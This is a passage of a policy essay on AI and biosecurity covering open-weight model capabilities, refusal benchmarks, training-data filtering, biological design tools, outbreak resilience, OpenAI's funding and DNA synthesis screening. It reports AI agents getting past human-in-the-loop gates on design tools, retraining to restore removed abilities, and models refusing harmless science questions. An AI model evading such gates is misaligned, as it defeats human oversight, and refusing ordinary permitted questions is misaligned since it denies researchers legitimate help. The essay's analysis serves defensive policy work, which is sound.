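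A high general score can also hide a weakness in a particular field. American and British government testers examined K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Five Things* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the best American models scored 76.2%. K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of 41 tasks, and the American models did so in about 20. Across many models, though, general ability is a fair guide to ability in a particular field. Epoch AI found a correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, compared with 0.79 within a field, according to the newsletter *Weekly Recap (January 30, 2026)*.

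No government appears to have published a similar assessment of K3's biological capabilities, and the other evidence is patchy. In April 2026 SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open and closed models, and GPT-5.5 came first or close to first on every test. Reflection's small planning trial compared K3 only with Beam.

An informal test from September is more suggestive. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a harmless question about preparing clinical samples to several models, and an experienced molecular biologist graded their reports. K3 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85%. Claude Opus 5 got 75%, as did K3 when set to think less. Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one grader can't establish a ranking, but the open models were clearly useful to a professional.

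The best evidence about open models in biology is about which requests they refuse. For the BioTIER test, 15 specialists wrote 398 prompts that a public model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio tested 52 models on them. The strictest closed models refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions. The test records only whether a model refuses, so a small, old model can do badly even if it has no dangerous information to give.

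SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are free. This applies less well to the hundreds of ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's report than to someone who has planned an attack for months. Many of those users had probably never downloaded a model, and might have stopped after a refusal.

### Testing a model before giving it away

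A developer can't correct a released model, so it has to look for dangers beforehand. OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It would have learned little from ordinary tests, because users could retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained a version to be as capable in biology as they could make it and let it browse the web (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

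Even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated as High. It was slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available, but OpenAI judged the difference too small to add to what anyone could already do, and released the model. The test did not change the published version, so users lost no useful ability.

The result applies to one model and to the retraining methods of 2025. Comparing each release with what is already public can also miss a large increase that builds up over many releases. If every new open-weight model were 5% more useful to an attacker than the best existing one, no single release would look like a big step, but after ten releases the increase would be 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

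Moonshot instead compares K3.1 Pro with closed models that have been public for at least three months, and says its hacking ability remains behind theirs. If every developer followed this standard, open models would never be the most dangerous available, but they would improve as fast as closed ones.

Testing also protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails. The official assessment of K3 appeared on 23 July, after Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights on 27 July.

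### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. If this works, retraining has no hidden knowledge to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used an automatic filter to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

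The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of biothreat-related material, and were more than ten times as robust as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, so filtering offers less protection against a user who has the right papers and needs help understanding them.

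We don't know whether this would hold in a model like K3, which is about 400 times as large. A stronger model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. The filtered model would also be less helpful to virologists, which tests on unrelated subjects don't show.

Anthropic and the company AE Studio addressed that cost in July 2026. Their method, GRAM, directs certain kinds of knowledge into separate compartments of the model during training, and the developer can remove a compartment before release. *Five Things* reports that they tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and some specialised programming. Removing a compartment withheld the chosen knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it resisted retraining much better than an established method of removing knowledge from a finished model. One training run can produce a full version for vetted virologists and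 a reduced one for everyone else. A company could publish the weights of the reduced version, but the method has not yet faced the sustained attacks that a popular open model would attract.

Moonshot is the only leading open-weight developer publicly known to have tried something like this at full scale, and it did so for hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related data from the later stages of the model's training. A version trained with the data solved 90.5% of Moonshot's tasks in exploiting software flaws, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the model remained very capable. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which had presumably already learned a good deal about security, and general programming skill carries over to hacking. *Deep Ignorance* started with an untrained model, which is probably one reason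 its filtering worked better.

### Biological design tools

People can download biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools predict the shape of a protein, propose new proteins or model stretches of DNA. University laboratories and research institutes make many of them, as do companies such as Google DeepMind. RFdiffusion, for instance, came from the University of Washington, and the Arc Institute led the work on the DNA model Evo 2.

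Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Scientists normally publish their code so that others can check and extend it, and an academic group rarely has the staff to vet users or run a monitored service. Chatbot safeguards also don't transfer well to these tools. A classifier can often recognise a dangerous request in English, but a design tool receives a sequence or a shape, which may look the same whether the user wants a medicine or a toxin.

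Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of training instead. The evidence is mixed on whether this protection lasts. According to *Five Things*, Czech researchers found that the protein model ESM3 was very good at filling in missing parts of known proteins, so it is unclear how much data a developer would have to remove. A team at the University of Texas at Austin found that Evo had learned something about the properties of viruses from ordinary DNA. In a small study by the research organisation GovAI, an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude to help retrain Evo 2 on viral data. These findings do not show that anyone could design a working pathogen with these tools.

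Until recently, people needed training to choose and run biological tools, which offered some protection against misuse. AI agents are weakening that protection. RAND reported in June 2026 that agents picked the right biological tool about 80% of the time, although their accuracy and reliability were mixed.

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed managed access, which applies trusted access to design tools. According to *Weekly Recap (January 30, 2026)*, developers would sort tools by risk, set criteria for legitimate users, verify users' identities and oversee their activity. Low-risk tools could stay open. This seems proportionate, but it would work best for new tools, because nobody can recall the ones that laboratories around the world have already copied.

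A RAND study from July shows why it matters where a check runs. The researchers added gates to design tools to stop AI agents from using them without a human. These included written warnings, licence terms and questions that the user had to answer. *Five Things* reports that agents built on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude got past them. The gates came with the software, so whoever ran the software also controlled the gates. A developer that keeps a tool on its own server and checks identities there has a much better chance of stopping such agents, but it has to run the server and researchers have to wait for approval.

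Some tools may become proprietary anyway, for commercial reasons. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that the shortage of good biological data will widen the gap between open and proprietary systems, since companies can pay for experiments that universities can't afford.

### The case for openness

Open models have advantages for science. A researcher can repeat an analysis years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed one. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers. Laboratories with little money can adapt a free model to a local disease. According to bede.im, Claude has refused questions as basic as the structure of DNA, while open-weight models answer consistently. In July 2026, 22 large technology companies signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

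Defenders also benefit from models that no company controls. Moonshot argues that people who protect old software need capable models, and a public-health laboratory outside the rich countries could make the same argument. If only three or four American companies had the best biology models, everyone else would depend on those companies' rules and on the US government's.

Most of these benefits don't require knowledge of the small part of biology that is most dangerous. A hospital can analyse its patients' genomes with a model trained without data on weapons, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that removing such data does little harm to a model's other abilities. The argument for openness is therefore strong against a general ban on open weights, but much weaker against filtering training data or checking who uses a few high-risk tools. The hard cases are virologists and vaccine researchers, who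 need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. Managed access would serve them if approval were quick and open to small laboratories, but no one has yet shown that this can be done at scale.

### How soon blocking stops being enough

Epoch AI's index of general ability allows a rough check on Altman's timing. GPT-5 scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap widely, so the two are about level. OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in August 2025, deciding that it needed special biological safeguards. Eight months later, anyone could download a model of similar general ability without those safeguards.

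Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 even earlier, on 27 January 2026, the day after the town hall. Its general score is 148.2, slightly above those of o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Active Site's volunteers used models of that generation without classifiers, much as they would have used an open model, and the models did not make them more likely to finish the laboratory work. If K2.5 is as good at biology as its general score suggests, its release probably gave novices modest help, but not enough to make a weapon.

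Newer models are a greater concern, particularly in the hands of trained biologists. If open models trail by four to ten months, they would match GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, between January and July 2027. K3.1 Pro has already overtaken Astra on one general index, but K3's poor results in hacking are a reason not to assume that it has also done so in biology.

Developers could still lengthen the gap. NTI notes that Alibaba, which has been a major source of open models, may be moving towards closed releases, and some analysts expect China to restrict models that it considers dangerous. But one capable developer that keeps publishing its models can supply everyone. As a forecast about access, Altman's "much longer" looks like a year or two from January 2026 for the most capable models. Open models have probably already reached the level OpenAI first called High.

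## Resilience as the alternative

If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, some people will eventually get the help that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold. Altman's answer was resilience, and he expected AI to help build it. He was right that society needs defences that work whatever model an attacker used. These defences would also protect people from natural outbreaks. But many of them take years to build, and AI speeds up only part of the work. The money that OpenAI and its foundation have publicly assigned to particular biological defences is also a small fraction of their headline pledges. The evidence therefore supports adding resilience to blocking much more strongly than replacing blocking with resilience.

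### Where prevention ends

Prevention means stopping an attack, while resilience means limiting the harm when prevention fails. Refusing a dangerous request to a chatbot and locking a laboratory freezer are both forms of prevention. Detecting a new virus in sewage is part of resilience, because people are already infected by then.

Some accounts of resilience also include prevention. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the non-profit that controls OpenAI, includes making it harder for malicious people to get expertise, equipment and materials. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues' *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses "resilience" alone to mean a lasting ability to reduce harm and recover quickly, but the strategy named in its title starts with prevention and includes binding rules for AI models. People who say they favour resilience can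 therefore disagree about whether AI companies should keep blocking.

### The fire comparison

At the town hall, Altman borrowed Zaremba's comparison between AI and fire. Zaremba's essay lists the protections that cities built up over time: fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Most of them have a rough equivalent in biology. (Smoke alarms are an addition to his list.)

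| Protection against fire | Nearest equivalent in biology |
|---|---|
| Fire-resistant materials | Clean indoor air, and immunity from vaccines given in advance |
| Building codes | Ventilation standards for schools, offices and hospitals |
| Smoke alarms | Genetic sequencing of sewage and patients' samples |
| Hydrants | Stockpiles and spare factory capacity |
| Fire departments | Public-health agencies and hospitals |

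The comparison works best for protections that don't depend on the cause. A fireproof wall holds back a fire whether it began with lightning, a faulty wire or an arsonist. Air filters similarly remove a virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory.

The comparison with fire works less well for the way infections spread. People can see a fire, and it stops when it runs out of fuel or reaches a wide enough gap. An infected person may feel well enough to board a plane. A country with excellent hospitals and sequencing can still suffer badly because another country noticed an outbreak too late.

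Attackers also differ from fires in that they can look for gaps in the defences. Zaremba partly allows for this by prioritising "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which work without anyone knowing in advance which organism to expect. These leave fewer gaps to exploit, though a defence against airborne viruses doesn't protect against contaminated food.

Cities kept their laws against arson when they adopted fire codes, and they still restrict who can buy explosives. Zaremba's other main example is electricity, whose safety he credits to insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories, as well as to wider standards and public investment. Insulation is a safeguard in the product, and its closest counterpart in AI is a safeguard in the model. His examples are therefore a poor argument for moving away from blocking.

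Zaremba himself raises the problem that resilience takes time to build. By his account, it took millennia for fire and decades for electricity, while AI is changing within years. How serious this problem is depends on the defence.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Health authorities usually discover an outbreak after patients fall ill, doctors order tests and laboratories report the results. Most of those tests look for a particular germ, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then compares the fragments with known organisms and flags anything unusual, including signs of genetic engineering.

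Sewage is convenient to test because one sample can cover many thousands of people, but sewage dilutes the virus heavily. Nasal swabs give a stronger signal but cover fewer people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects sewage data from more than a thousand sites, mostly to track a short list of known diseases. Sequencing that could find an unknown virus operates on a much smaller scale.

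SecureBio, which also runs the virology tests described earlier, is one of the groups trying to expand it. Its *Building a three day early warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio plans to do this within a year, and to extend its nasal-swab programme to three more cities. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because the materials are expensive.

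If infections double every four days, they grow almost sevenfold in eleven days (2^(11/4) ≈ 6.7). Officials who acted at once on the faster laboratory's result would therefore face about a seventh as many infections as if they had waited for the slower one. They would lose that advantage if they spent the eleven days arguing about whether the signal was real.

SecureBio also wants to reach an average of 80 billion pairs of genetic reads a week. Volume matters because a new virus is extremely rare in sewage at first. Suppose it accounted for one read pair in a billion. A week's sequencing would then contain about 80 traces of it, enough to investigate, while a system a hundredth of the size would probably find one or none. (The one in a billion is only an illustration.)

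SecureBio already uses an AI-driven system to analyse the flags that its software raises. But it expects most of the extra speed to come from better transport, automated sample preparation and more efficient use of computers, which would require little new research.

SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take "significantly more money and effort". Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to set legal requirements for coverage and detection times in the United States. They also propose a trust fund that would pay for monitoring over several years and release emergency money automatically. This would address governments' familiar habit of losing interest in public health between outbreaks.

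### Diagnostics

Officials can learn from sequencing that a new virus is spreading, but doctors also need to know which patients have it. The standard laboratory test, PCR, copies a stretch of genetic material distinctive to the virus until there is enough to detect. Scientists can design such a test quickly once they know the virus's sequence. In January 2020, German researchers had a test for the new coronavirus within days of Chinese scientists publishing its genome.

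Producing a reliable test for millions of people took much longer. The CDC sent kits to American laboratories in early February, but part of the kit didn't work in many of them, which delayed testing by weeks. Regulators didn't authorise an over-the-counter home test until December. Manufacturers have since shown that they can make rapid tests by the hundred million, so the weakness now is the months before production on that scale begins.

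AI could help scientists choose which part of a virus to test for, or help doctors interpret confusing results. OpenAI's June action plan includes designing diagnostics and interpreting complex evidence, but gives no estimate of the time this would save. The experience of 2020 suggests that faster test design would save a few days, while better arrangements for checking, approving and manufacturing tests could save weeks or months.

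### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines train the immune system before a person is exposed to a virus. Antibody drugs supply ready-made proteins that attach to the virus and can stop it from entering cells. These drugs protect people almost immediately, which is useful in an emergency, but they have usually been expensive and their protection fades.

Covid vaccines were developed faster than any before them. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design of their vaccine in two days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Almost all the remaining time went on trials, manufacturing and approval.

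This limits how much AI can help with a vaccine after an outbreak has started. If design takes two days out of 326, an AI model that designs a vaccine instantly would shorten the process by less than 1%. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the total to 100 days. That would require factories, trial sites and regulators to be ready in advance.

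AI may be more useful before an outbreak, when there is time to try many designs. Red Queen Bio, an American company that OpenAI backs, uses AI to design antibodies, tests them in a laboratory and feeds the results back into its models. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is starting with influenza and later wants to target coronaviruses and relatives of Ebola and smallpox. Its chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, says that antibodies that bind more tightly work in smaller doses, so a factory could protect more people with the same output.

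The company plans its first clinical trials for 2027. Those trials will matter more than any laboratory result, because most drugs that look promising beforehand fail in people. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) put the failure rate at 90%. They expect many of the remaining advances against disease to need new observations as well as better models. Faster design gives researchers more candidates, but they still have to test which ones are safe and effective.

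### Cleaner air and protective equipment

Many of the most dangerous viruses spread through the air. Ventilation brings in fresh air, filters trap particles, and some ultraviolet lamps inactivate viruses in a room. Respirators are close-fitting masks that protect the wearer, and a properly fitted N95 filters out at least 95% of test particles. None of these measures requires anyone to identify the virus first, so they can work from the first day of an outbreak.

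Engineers often estimate the benefit of clean air with the Wells-Riley equation:

P = 1 − e^(−D)

P is a person's chance of infection, and D is the average infectious dose they breathe in. In a well-mixed room, D is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If D is 0.5, the chance of infection is 39%. Tripling the clean air supply reduces D to 0.167 and the chance to 15%.

The effect grows as an outbreak spreads. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and 70% of those infections happen in shared indoor spaces outside the home. If cleaner air prevented 60% of the infections in those spaces, each person would infect 2.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 1.45 others. A single case would then lead to about 41 new cases in the tenth round of infection, instead of more than 9,500. If respirators also prevented a third of the remaining infections, each person would infect just under one other,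 and the outbreak would shrink. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how several imperfect defences can together stop an outbreak that none could stop alone.

Few buildings have this protection today. Hospitals clean the air in operating theatres and isolation rooms. Since 2023 the CDC has advised at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied buildings, but most schools and offices are not legally required to meet that target. Upgrading them would take years, although portable filters are much quicker to install. Governments can stockpile respirators, which last for years in storage, but in 2020 many hospitals ran short within weeks.

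Respirators and clean indoor air are the defence that depends least on knowing what an attacker will do, but AI adds little to them at present. OpenAI suggests that AI could speed up the development of better respirators and clean-air technology, and it might also help engineers find badly ventilated rooms. However, AI can do little to accelerate this defence, because somebody would still have to install the equipment and pay for the electricity.

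### What OpenAI has built since the warning

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, drug discovery and medical research, in April 2026. On 29 May, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a defensive programme based on the model. The programme sponsors access for vetted developers working on tools such as outbreak models, early detection and screening, and offers the model to selected government teams in the United States and allied countries. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, accepted projects can connect their software to the model for free.

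OpenAI described plans with three partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which combines supercomputing with laboratory tests to design drugs and vaccines, is examining how AI could help it choose better candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for screening altered enzymes. CEPI is getting access to the model for its 100-day vaccine effort. OpenAI reported no vaccine, drug or detection system that the model had improved. That is reasonable for a launch, but the programme is not yet evidence for Altman's claim that AI helps defenders.

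OpenAI has since widened access to GPT-Rosalind. In October it offered university laboratories sponsored use, as described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. On 30 October it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a newer version. The addendum covers tests of useful work, such as medicinal chemistry, and tests of dangerous biological ability, and the same skill can appear in both.

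The broader strategy is in the action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI released on 4 June. It has five pillars:

1. **Equipping defenders:** trusted access for public-health agencies, national laboratories and other vetted institutions.
2. **Medical countermeasures:** faster research on vaccines and drugs, with outside experts checking what the models produce.
3. **Early warning:** better analysis of sequencing data and other signs of an outbreak, including in agriculture.
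4. **Diagnostics, preparedness and response:** planning exercises and disease modelling, as well as work on tests, respirators and clean air.
5. **Measurement:** studies of both the risk of misuse and the benefit to defenders.

The plan covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI also concedes that software is not enough, because "biology is physical".

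The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's progress. OpenAI writes that people should judge its work by results such as faster scientific response and earlier warning, but it doesn't say how much faster or earlier. SecureBio's promise to go from fourteen days to three within a year is much easier to test.

### Money pledged and money assigned

OpenAI was investing in biodefence companies before Altman's warning. In October 2025 it joined two investment firms in putting $30 million into Valthos, a New York company that makes software to detect and counter biological threats, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). A month later it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio. Both totals include money from other investors.

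*OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (Seetharaman, 2025) reports that Altman was due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio because he had invested in the company it came from. OpenAI said he took no part in approving the deal and that board members without a conflict of interest reviewed it. Even so, Altman has a financial interest in one of the defences he recommends. That is a reason to look for support from people without such an interest, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

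Most of the large sums come from the OpenAI Foundation and cover much more than biology. The table's entries range from a general commitment to a grant with a named recipient.

| Announcement | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's long-term commitment | $25 billion | Health research and AI resilience together |
| Foundation's commitment for the next year | At least $1 billion | Several programmes, including jobs and health |
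| Foundation's resilience grants | More than $130 million | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| Grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million | Early detection of outbreaks |
| OpenAI's contribution to a British laboratory | £100 million | Computing and model credits, not cash |

The $25 billion has no published schedule. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025) noted in December that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would make the grants. Zaremba writes only that the Foundation "expects to invest" the money "in the years ahead". The commitment of at least $1 billion has a clearer timetable, but it covers several programmes, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which doesn't give biology's share.

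When Zaremba published his essay, the OpenAI Foundation was still finalising the $130 million in resilience grants and promised details soon. Its home page, which carries news up to 21 September, still lists his essay as the latest item on that programme. The Foundation hasn't published a breakdown by area, but an equal split among the four would give biology about $32 million. SecureBio's grant, which will fund work over the coming year, is the clearest case of money assigned to a specific biological defence.

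Scientific American describes a much smaller set of OpenAI grants, worth $1 million, whose recipients included the Nuclear Threat Initiative. SecureBio and the Initiative also assess AI risks, so this funding could create a conflict of interest. SecureBio says that its detection and AI-testing teams have separate leaders and budgets, and that the grant doesn't limit what it can publish. Those protections are sensible, but an organisation may still hesitate to anger a large donor.

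The British contribution is nominally larger. On 24 October the UK government announced an independent AI Biosecurity Lab that will work first on early detection and on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of government funding, £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support from Anthropic. Credits are useful for analysing data, but the lab can't use them to pay a nurse or buy a sequencing machine. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the government did not name a director, site or start date, or say over what period it would spend its share.

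These sums are small compared with US federal spending on medical preparedness. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave about $1 billion to BARDA, the federal agency that helps companies develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It gave another $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys such products when they have no commercial market, and $980 million to the national stockpile of medical supplies. The total of about $2.8 billion excludes biodefence research by the military and the National Institutes of Health. The Foundation's $130 million would be less than 5% of that total even if all of it went to biology, and SecureBio's grant is about 0.6%.

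Government decisions therefore matter far more than OpenAI's at present. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. That is nearly four times what the Foundation's resilience grants promised across all four areas. mRNA vaccines are valuable in an emergency because manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new virus.

The Foundation could change this by spending the $25 billion quickly and giving biology a large share, but it has published no commitment to do so. A tenth of the money, spent over five years, would be $500 million a year, enough to expand sequencing or stockpile respirators on a national scale.

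### Whether resilience should come first

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a fuller version of Altman's argument. They oppose relying on "nonproliferation", or trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build such models, and a single leak or release can defeat the policy. Restrictions also concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have the technology. Resilience spreads protection over many places, so one failure does less damage.

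Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful, as Anthropic found in its poxvirus and toxin cases. The progress of open-weight models supports their doubts about keeping the technology in a few hands. But they expect AI to change society over decades, as people and institutions slowly adopt it, which would leave time to build defences. That assumption is less reliable in biology, where one capable group could misuse a new model long before most businesses had learned to use it well.

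Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think resilience can also deter attacks, because good defences make adversaries less confident that an attack will "succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage". Better attribution, or working out who was responsible, adds the fear of punishment. The argument is most persuasive for states and organised groups with political aims. A cult that wants to kill as many people as possible may attack anyway, particularly if its members overestimate their chances.

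The Belfer Center's contributors also see a continuing role for blocking. They want federal rules for advanced models that exceed set thresholds, with biosecurity tests before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards and mandatory incident reporting. Companies that take strong precautions could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. On this view, the possibility that safeguards will fail is a reason both to regulate them and to build other defences.

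Critics of resilience worry most that defenders won't have enough time. Olivia Scharfman, a biotechnology fellow at the Institute for Progress, told the Wall Street Journal that attackers "have as much time as they want", while defenders don't have years to design a countermeasure. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI helps attackers faster than defenders because physical defences "[do] not scale by Moore's law", the decades-long trend towards cheaper computing. Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, barely enough time for a city to choose a contractor for its schools' ventilation.

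This comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because an attacker also has slow and difficult physical work to do. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine programme has to reach millions of people. The point about time therefore still holds for vaccines and buildings, but less so for sequencing, where a well-funded group expects a large improvement within a year. Scharfman and Strahle themselves call for more defence, in layers that delay, detect, withstand and combat an attack.

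Resilience can also move responsibility from AI companies to the public. OpenAI earns money from its models, while taxpayers would pay for most of the sewage tests, vaccine factories and cleaner air. In its action plan, OpenAI asks governments to fund places to test the technology, support manufacturing and modernise how they buy equipment, but doesn't say how much it would contribute itself. If a company could point to public defences whenever its safeguards failed, it would have less reason to strengthen those safeguards.

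The usual reply is that governments need these defences anyway, because natural pandemics will continue. That justifies public spending on resilience in general, but it doesn't settle who should pay for any extra protection that AI makes necessary. Lawmakers could charge the companies a levy or make them liable for some of the harm. So far OpenAI has not used resilience as an excuse to stop blocking, and it has extended its biological safeguards since the town hall.

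Many specialists reject the choice between blocking and resilience. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered system of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced". To see why layers help, suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack that would kill a million people, so the expected number of deaths is 20,000. Blocking that halved the chance would reduce this to 10,000, and so would defences that halved the deaths. Both together would reduce it to 5,000.

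In the same example, either measure prevents 10,000 expected deaths alone but only another 5,000 once the other is in place, so a government with a limited budget still has to ask which will do more for the next dollar. Companies pay for most of the blocking, so giving it up would save governments little. Blocking is also useful while slower defences are unfinished, even if it stops only some attackers.

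Planning around how long each defence takes is more useful than choosing between blocking and resilience. Blocking may work for the most capable models for another year or two, and in that time governments could stockpile respirators, install portable air filters and pay for faster sequencing. Better-ventilated buildings and drugs against whole families of viruses will take longer, so work has to start now for them to be ready by the time safeguards on the models matter less.

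## Checking orders for synthetic DNA

In June 2026 Altman joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and dozens of others in asking Congress to require every seller of made-to-order DNA to check its orders and customers, a practice called synthesis screening. Many large sellers already do this voluntarily. From November 2026 a federal policy will require it for purchases by federally funded researchers, but Congress has not extended the requirement to other buyers. Screening can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used, but it misses some dangerous orders and can't stop an attack that doesn't depend on bought DNA.

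### Prevention at the supplier

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a sequence on a computer. A researcher sends the sequence to a supplier and receives the DNA by post. Vaccine developers and university laboratories rely on this service. Someone trying to turn a dangerous design into physical material might need it too, and the supplier could refuse the order. The supplier's check is the same whether the buyer got advice from ChatGPT, a downloaded open-weight model, a biological design tool or a textbook.

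Screening therefore falls between Altman's two categories. Like blocking, it is a form of prevention, but it remains useful after someone releases a capable model without classifiers.

The June letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), similarly says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". It calls the evidence about AI's effect on present threats "genuinely mixed", which fairly describes the results of the trials with novices. The Foundation for American Innovation published the letter as one of its organisers, and the signatories include Sayash Kapoor, who argues against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

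The letter appeared late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). That week NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories, and more people signed later. The AI executives were asking for rules on DNA makers, which would cost their own companies little. But the heads of two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. An organiser told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the aim was to show lawmakers that both industries were concerned.

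The signatories also want sellers to keep records of orders, so investigators can trace a threat that got past the checks. Record-keeping is closer to resilience, because it helps after prevention has failed.

### How the checks work

To screen an order, software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and the supplier separately checks the customer. The sequence check is mostly automatic, but a human expert has to look at unclear results.

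The industry's main standard comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Five companies founded it in 2009, and its members now have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the consortium's protocol. When the software flags an order, an expert accepts it, rejects it or asks for more information about the customer. Members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and they keep records for eight years.

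Smaller companies don't have to build all this themselves. The non-profit IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software, and so does SecureDNA, which encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences. Encryption protects customers' commercial secrets and keeps attackers from using the list as a guide.

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report in favour of mandatory screening, says experts estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened. This gap matters more than its size suggests, because a buyer refused by one company may try another. No outside body confirms that the companies that do screen do it well.

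### AI-designed proteins and the software

In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft scientists, published a study in *Science* showing that screening tools failed to flag some potentially harmful proteins that AI tools had designed. The researchers worked with the makers of the screening tools on a fix, which improved detection considerably but still missed some designs. They did not make the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the missed designs would have worked.

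The result is a reason not to rely on screening alone, but it also shows an advantage of checking orders at the supplier. Suppliers can update their software to screen every later order, while a developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cite the study as a reason not to base regulation on fixed lists of sequences, which could quickly become obsolete. They want standards that test what a screening tool can detect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing such tests for several years.

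Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that recent technical advances, including more capable AI agents, have already forced them to change strategy. They expect improved software to help, but accept that screening may become "less robust than we previously hoped". Alexanian, who now runs Sentinel's work on DNA, co-wrote the *Science* study.

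### Federal rules since 2010

American officials spent 14 years recommending screening before they attached any money to it.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Health department guidance | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | White House framework | Federally funded life scientists must buy from suppliers that screen |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | Officials must revise or replace the framework |
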